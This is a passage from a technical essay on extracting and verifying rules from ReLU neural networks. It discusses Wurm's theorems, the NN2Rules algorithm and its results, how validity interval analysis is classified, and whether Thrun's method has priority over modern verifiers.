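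For a network with one input, the rules "if $x \le 0$, the output is 0" and "if $x \ge 0$, the output is 0" are together consistent and exhaustive, since they allow only the constant function 0. The first rule alone is consistent but not exhaustive, because ReLU also obeys it. If the second rule instead requires an output of 1 for every $x$ from −1 to 1, the two rules contradict at $x = 0$.

A sound extractor never produces an inconsistent rule set, because the network it analysed obeys every rule. If an extracted set is inconsistent, the extractor made a mistake. For rule sets from other sources, Wurm proves that checking consistency and checking exhaustiveness are both co-NP-hard. Consistency is easy to establish when the regions in the rules' conditions are separated by gaps and every conclusion allows at least one output. Some ReLU network then obeys all the rules, because it can output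 a constant on each region and change gradually in between.

Wurm's most striking theorem is that a finite set of propositional, oblique and $m$-of-$n$ rules can never pin down a ReLU network exactly unless the network's output is constant. The rules divide the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region a given condition holds either everywhere or nowhere. If the output isn't constant, it must slope somewhere inside one of these regions. Suppose that it equals $x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and consider a second network that agrees with the first outside this range and computes

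$$N'(x) = x + \tfrac12 \min(x,\, 1-x)$$

inside it. The two networks agree at both ends of the range, but at $x = 0.5$ the second outputs 0.75 instead of 0.5. The second network's outputs still lie between 0 and 1, and any conclusion that applies to this region must already allow all of those values. The second network therefore obeys every rule that the first one does.

The theorem applies to numerical outputs, not to classes. A ReLU classifier has finitely many linear pieces, and its classes have flat boundaries within each piece. Finitely many oblique rules can therefore describe the classes exactly, though the number of rules may be enormous. Box rules can describe the classes exactly only if all the boundaries are parallel to the axes.

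### An extractor with exact rules

An exact description of even a small network's classes can be long. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) presents an algorithm that converts a ReLU network with categorical inputs into a list of rules that always agrees with the network. Each feature has a fixed list of possible values, with one input unit per value. The unit for the feature's current value is 1, and the feature's other units are 0. Numerical features first have to be sorted into bins.

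Their example is a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). It has two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(4\,\mathrm{red} + \mathrm{yellow} + \mathrm{small} + 2\,\mathrm{medium} + 2\,\mathrm{big} - 5),$$
$$h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(3\,\mathrm{red} + 2\,\mathrm{yellow} + 2\,\mathrm{small} + 3\,\mathrm{medium} + 3\,\mathrm{big} - 5).$$

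The tomato counts as ripe if $h_1 + h_2 - 1$ is positive.

The algorithm first subtracts each feature's smallest weight from all of that feature's weights and adds that smallest weight to the bias. For $h_1$ this leaves 3 for red, 1 for medium, 1 for big, 0 for the other values and a bias of −3. No weight is now negative, so any feature that a rule leaves unspecified can only raise the net input. A red tomato gives a net input of at least 0, so the unit is on and its activation is $\mathrm{medium} + \mathrm{big}$. A yellow one gives at most −2, so the unit is off. This test is the lower bound from interval propagation, tightened because each feature has exactly one value.

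In each of these cases the hidden unit is a known linear function of the inputs, so the algorithm can add up the hidden units while preserving how they vary together. For red tomatoes, both hidden units equal $\mathrm{medium} + \mathrm{big}$, and the final sum is 1 for medium or big tomatoes and −1 for small ones. For yellow tomatoes, the sum is always −1. This gives two rules for when a tomato is ripe, one for red and medium tomatoes and one for red and big tomatoes.

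Validity interval analysis can confirm both rules in one run. We fix the colour to red, exclude small and let the units for medium and big vary between 0 and 1. Intervals alone allow both units to be 0, which would leave the rule undecided. Adding the linear constraint $\mathrm{medium} + \mathrm{big} = 1$ makes both hidden activations exactly 1. The final sum is then 1, which contradicts the assumption that the tomato isn't ripe.

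Lal and Mithal tested their algorithm on four public data sets, using networks with two hidden layers of six and three units. The table gives the size of each network, calculated from its layers, and the number of rules for the positive class. The shorter list keeps only the rules that match at least one training example. The last two columns show how often this shorter list agrees with the network, first on all test examples and then on those the network gets wrong.

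| Data set | Weights and biases | Possible inputs | Rules in the exact list | Rules in the shorter list | Agreement, all test examples | Agreement, network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 277 | 108,864 | 12,802 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Contraception | 199 | 18,432 | 2,064 | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery | 193 | 12,960 | 280 | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Cars | 157 | 1,728 | 182 | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

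The exact lists are correct for every possible input, but these networks are small enough to check without such a method. A modern computer could run the Adult Income network on all 108,864 inputs in very little time. The guarantee also depends on the hidden units being ReLUs. The algorithm can handle logistic hidden units only by treating them as on or off, which is the approximation Thrun wanted to avoid.

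The shorter lists still guarantee agreement with the network when one of their rules applies, in which case both predict the positive class. Otherwise the list predicts the negative class, which may not match the network. On Nursery, leaving out 38 rules lowers the agreement on the network's errors from 100% to 53.1%. Those rules cover parts of the input space with no training examples, where the network could plausibly go wrong, so a person debugging it would want to see them.

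A decision tree trained to imitate the network had similar trouble. On Cars, it agreed with the network on only 38.5% of the network's errors. Because there are only two classes, the tree was right whenever it disagreed with a wrong prediction. This helped its accuracy but made it a worse explanation of the network, since someone reading the tree would miss most of the network's mistakes. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because the reported percentages are consistent with only 13 errors on Cars and 32 on Nursery. Lal and Mithal also used a simplified TREPAN that learned only from the original training inputs, without the extra inputs that TREPAN normally generates.

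### Are networks their own best description?

The results from NN2Rules allow a rough test of Thrun's remark that "neural networks are their own best description", and they clearly support it if the best description is the most compact exact one. In all four cases the network has fewer weights and biases than the exact list has rules, and a single rule can contain up to nine conditions. For Adult Income, the network has 277 weights and biases, while the list has 12,802 rules.

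Some of this length comes from the algorithm. To combine lists quickly, Lal and Mithal require each rule to assign values to the features in a fixed order, so a rule can mention the ninth feature only if it also mentions the first eight. Suppose a network's prediction for Adult Income depended only on the ninth feature, which has two values. One rule with one condition would describe it, but the algorithm would need 54,432 rules, one for each combination of values of the first eight. Lal and Mithal acknowledge this fragmentation, and a better algorithm would produce shorter lists.

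Thrun's remark is also not true of every network. The networks trained on the MONK's problems have short rule sets, and the puzzle network with no solution needs only one rule, whatever its size. Even where the network is the shortest exact description, a reader can't tell from 277 weights which people the network predicts will earn more than $50,000 a year. The remark seems right about the length of an exact and complete description, but it is less convincing as an argument against rules in general, because a user may need only a few true rules about one part of the input space.

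### Why the method has three labels

Researchers who classify rule extraction methods disagree about where validity interval analysis belongs. Craven calls it "global" because its rules relate inputs directly to outputs, whereas "local" methods extract rules for each unit and then combine them. *Understanding the data*, an undated tutorial, also calls it global. Lal and Mithal list it as "pedagogical", meaning that it treats the network as a black box. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list it as "eclectic", meaning that it examines the network's units but extracts rules that relate inputs directly to outputs.

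The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues is not fully consistent in how it classifies validity interval analysis. When it compares earlier surveys, it equates Craven's "global" with "pedagogical" and his "local" with "decompositional" and "eclectic". Craven labels validity interval analysis "global", which would make it pedagogical, but the review's table of methods lists it as eclectic. The review also uses "global" and "local" in a second sense, to distinguish explanations of the whole network from explanations of a single prediction.

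The labels conflict because they combine two properties, the information a method uses and the variables in its rules. TREPAN only runs the network, and its rules contain only inputs and outputs. Towell and Shavlik's method uses the weights and first produces rules about individual hidden units. Validity interval analysis uses every weight and bias, but its rules contain only inputs and outputs, so it belongs with TREPAN only if methods are classified by their rules.

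"Eclectic" is the most accurate of the three labels for validity interval analysis, and "pedagogical" is wrong under the usual definition. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box, so it must give the same result for two networks that compute the same function, provided that it tries the same inputs. Validity interval analysis can give different results for such networks. It leaves the rule "$y < 0.5$" undecided for the cancelling network, whose output is always 0, but proves it immediately for a network that outputs 0 from its bias alone. "Eclectic" would also suit verifiers such as α,β-CROWN, which read all the weights to prove statements about inputs and outputs.

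Thrun's emphasis on analysing the network "as a whole" may have encouraged the pedagogical label. He expected this approach to help with deep networks, where the errors of approximate methods can build up from layer to layer. His method avoids this because every rule it proves is true, whatever the network's depth. But its intervals can get looser with each layer, so it may prove fewer rules for deeper networks.

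### Priority, rediscovery and descent

Wurm writes in his abstract that, to his knowledge, "no attempt in verification was made until now" for extracted rules. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Gallant's 1993 test and Thrun's method both check whether a candidate rule holds for a given network. Wurm also cites the review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues, which describes validity interval analysis as one of two main approaches to validating extracted rules.

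It is fairer to read Wurm's claim in light of his paper's subject, the computational complexity of checking rules. Thrun gave a method that proves some rules but did not study how hard the general problem is, or whether a set of rules is consistent or exhaustive. Wurm may well be the first to treat these questions together for extracted rules. He made the claim only to the best of his knowledge, but it does show how easily a researcher in this area could overlook Thrun's work.

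Three claims about Thrun and modern verification are easy to confuse: priority (he published the idea first), independent rediscovery (later researchers reached similar methods on their own), and descent (later researchers learned the idea from him, directly or through others).

Thrun has a good claim to priority if the idea is stated narrowly. By 1993, long before the verifiers described here, he had a method for proving rules about whole trained networks by tightening intervals in both directions. The method built on existing techniques. Interval arithmetic is decades older, and the repeated narrowing is a form of constraint propagation, a general technique in which a program uses each constraint in turn to shrink the possible ranges of its variables.

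These common ancestors make independent rediscovery plausible, and some of the resemblance is unavoidable. Given one linear constraint and a box, each variable has only one tightest interval, and the slack formula computes it. A correct derivation gives the same formula whether it starts from rule extraction, as Thrun did, or from branch and bound, as Clip-and-Verify does. The matching formulas are therefore very weak evidence that one method was derived from the other.

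Citations are better evidence, and they show that rule-extraction researchers knew Thrun's work. The widely cited *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (1995) by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, which introduced the terms "pedagogical", "decompositional" and "eclectic", cites his 1993 report. Maire analysed the convergence of Thrun's algorithm, and McGarry and colleagues ran it with Maire's code. This later work does descend from Thrun's, but all of it is on rule extraction.

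Even in rule extraction, few researchers seem to have developed validity interval analysis further. The review by El Mekkaoui and colleagues covers 89 papers and 81 methods, but its entry for validity interval analysis lists only three papers, two by Thrun and one by Palade, Neagu and Patton. *Understanding the data* describes the method's rules as numerous and too specific, and asks whether anyone has used it much.

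Lal and Mithal cite Thrun but misstate his method. They write that when no solution remains, the algorithm concludes that the rule is false, but that outcome proves the rule true. The confusion may have come from a sentence in which Thrun misworded what a contradiction proves.

There is much less evidence that modern verification grew out of rule extraction. Forets and Schilling draw on both Thrun and Maire, but note that other researchers who compute preimages seemed unaware of this earlier work. Albool and Shoukry don't cite Thrun, and Gowal and colleagues trace their method to interval arithmetic.

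None of this shows whether the developers of the first neural network verifiers had read Thrun. A citation in their papers would show that they knew his work, but not that they took the idea from it. Without a citation, the claim that their methods came from his would need other evidence, such as an acknowledgement, shared code or a later account by someone involved.
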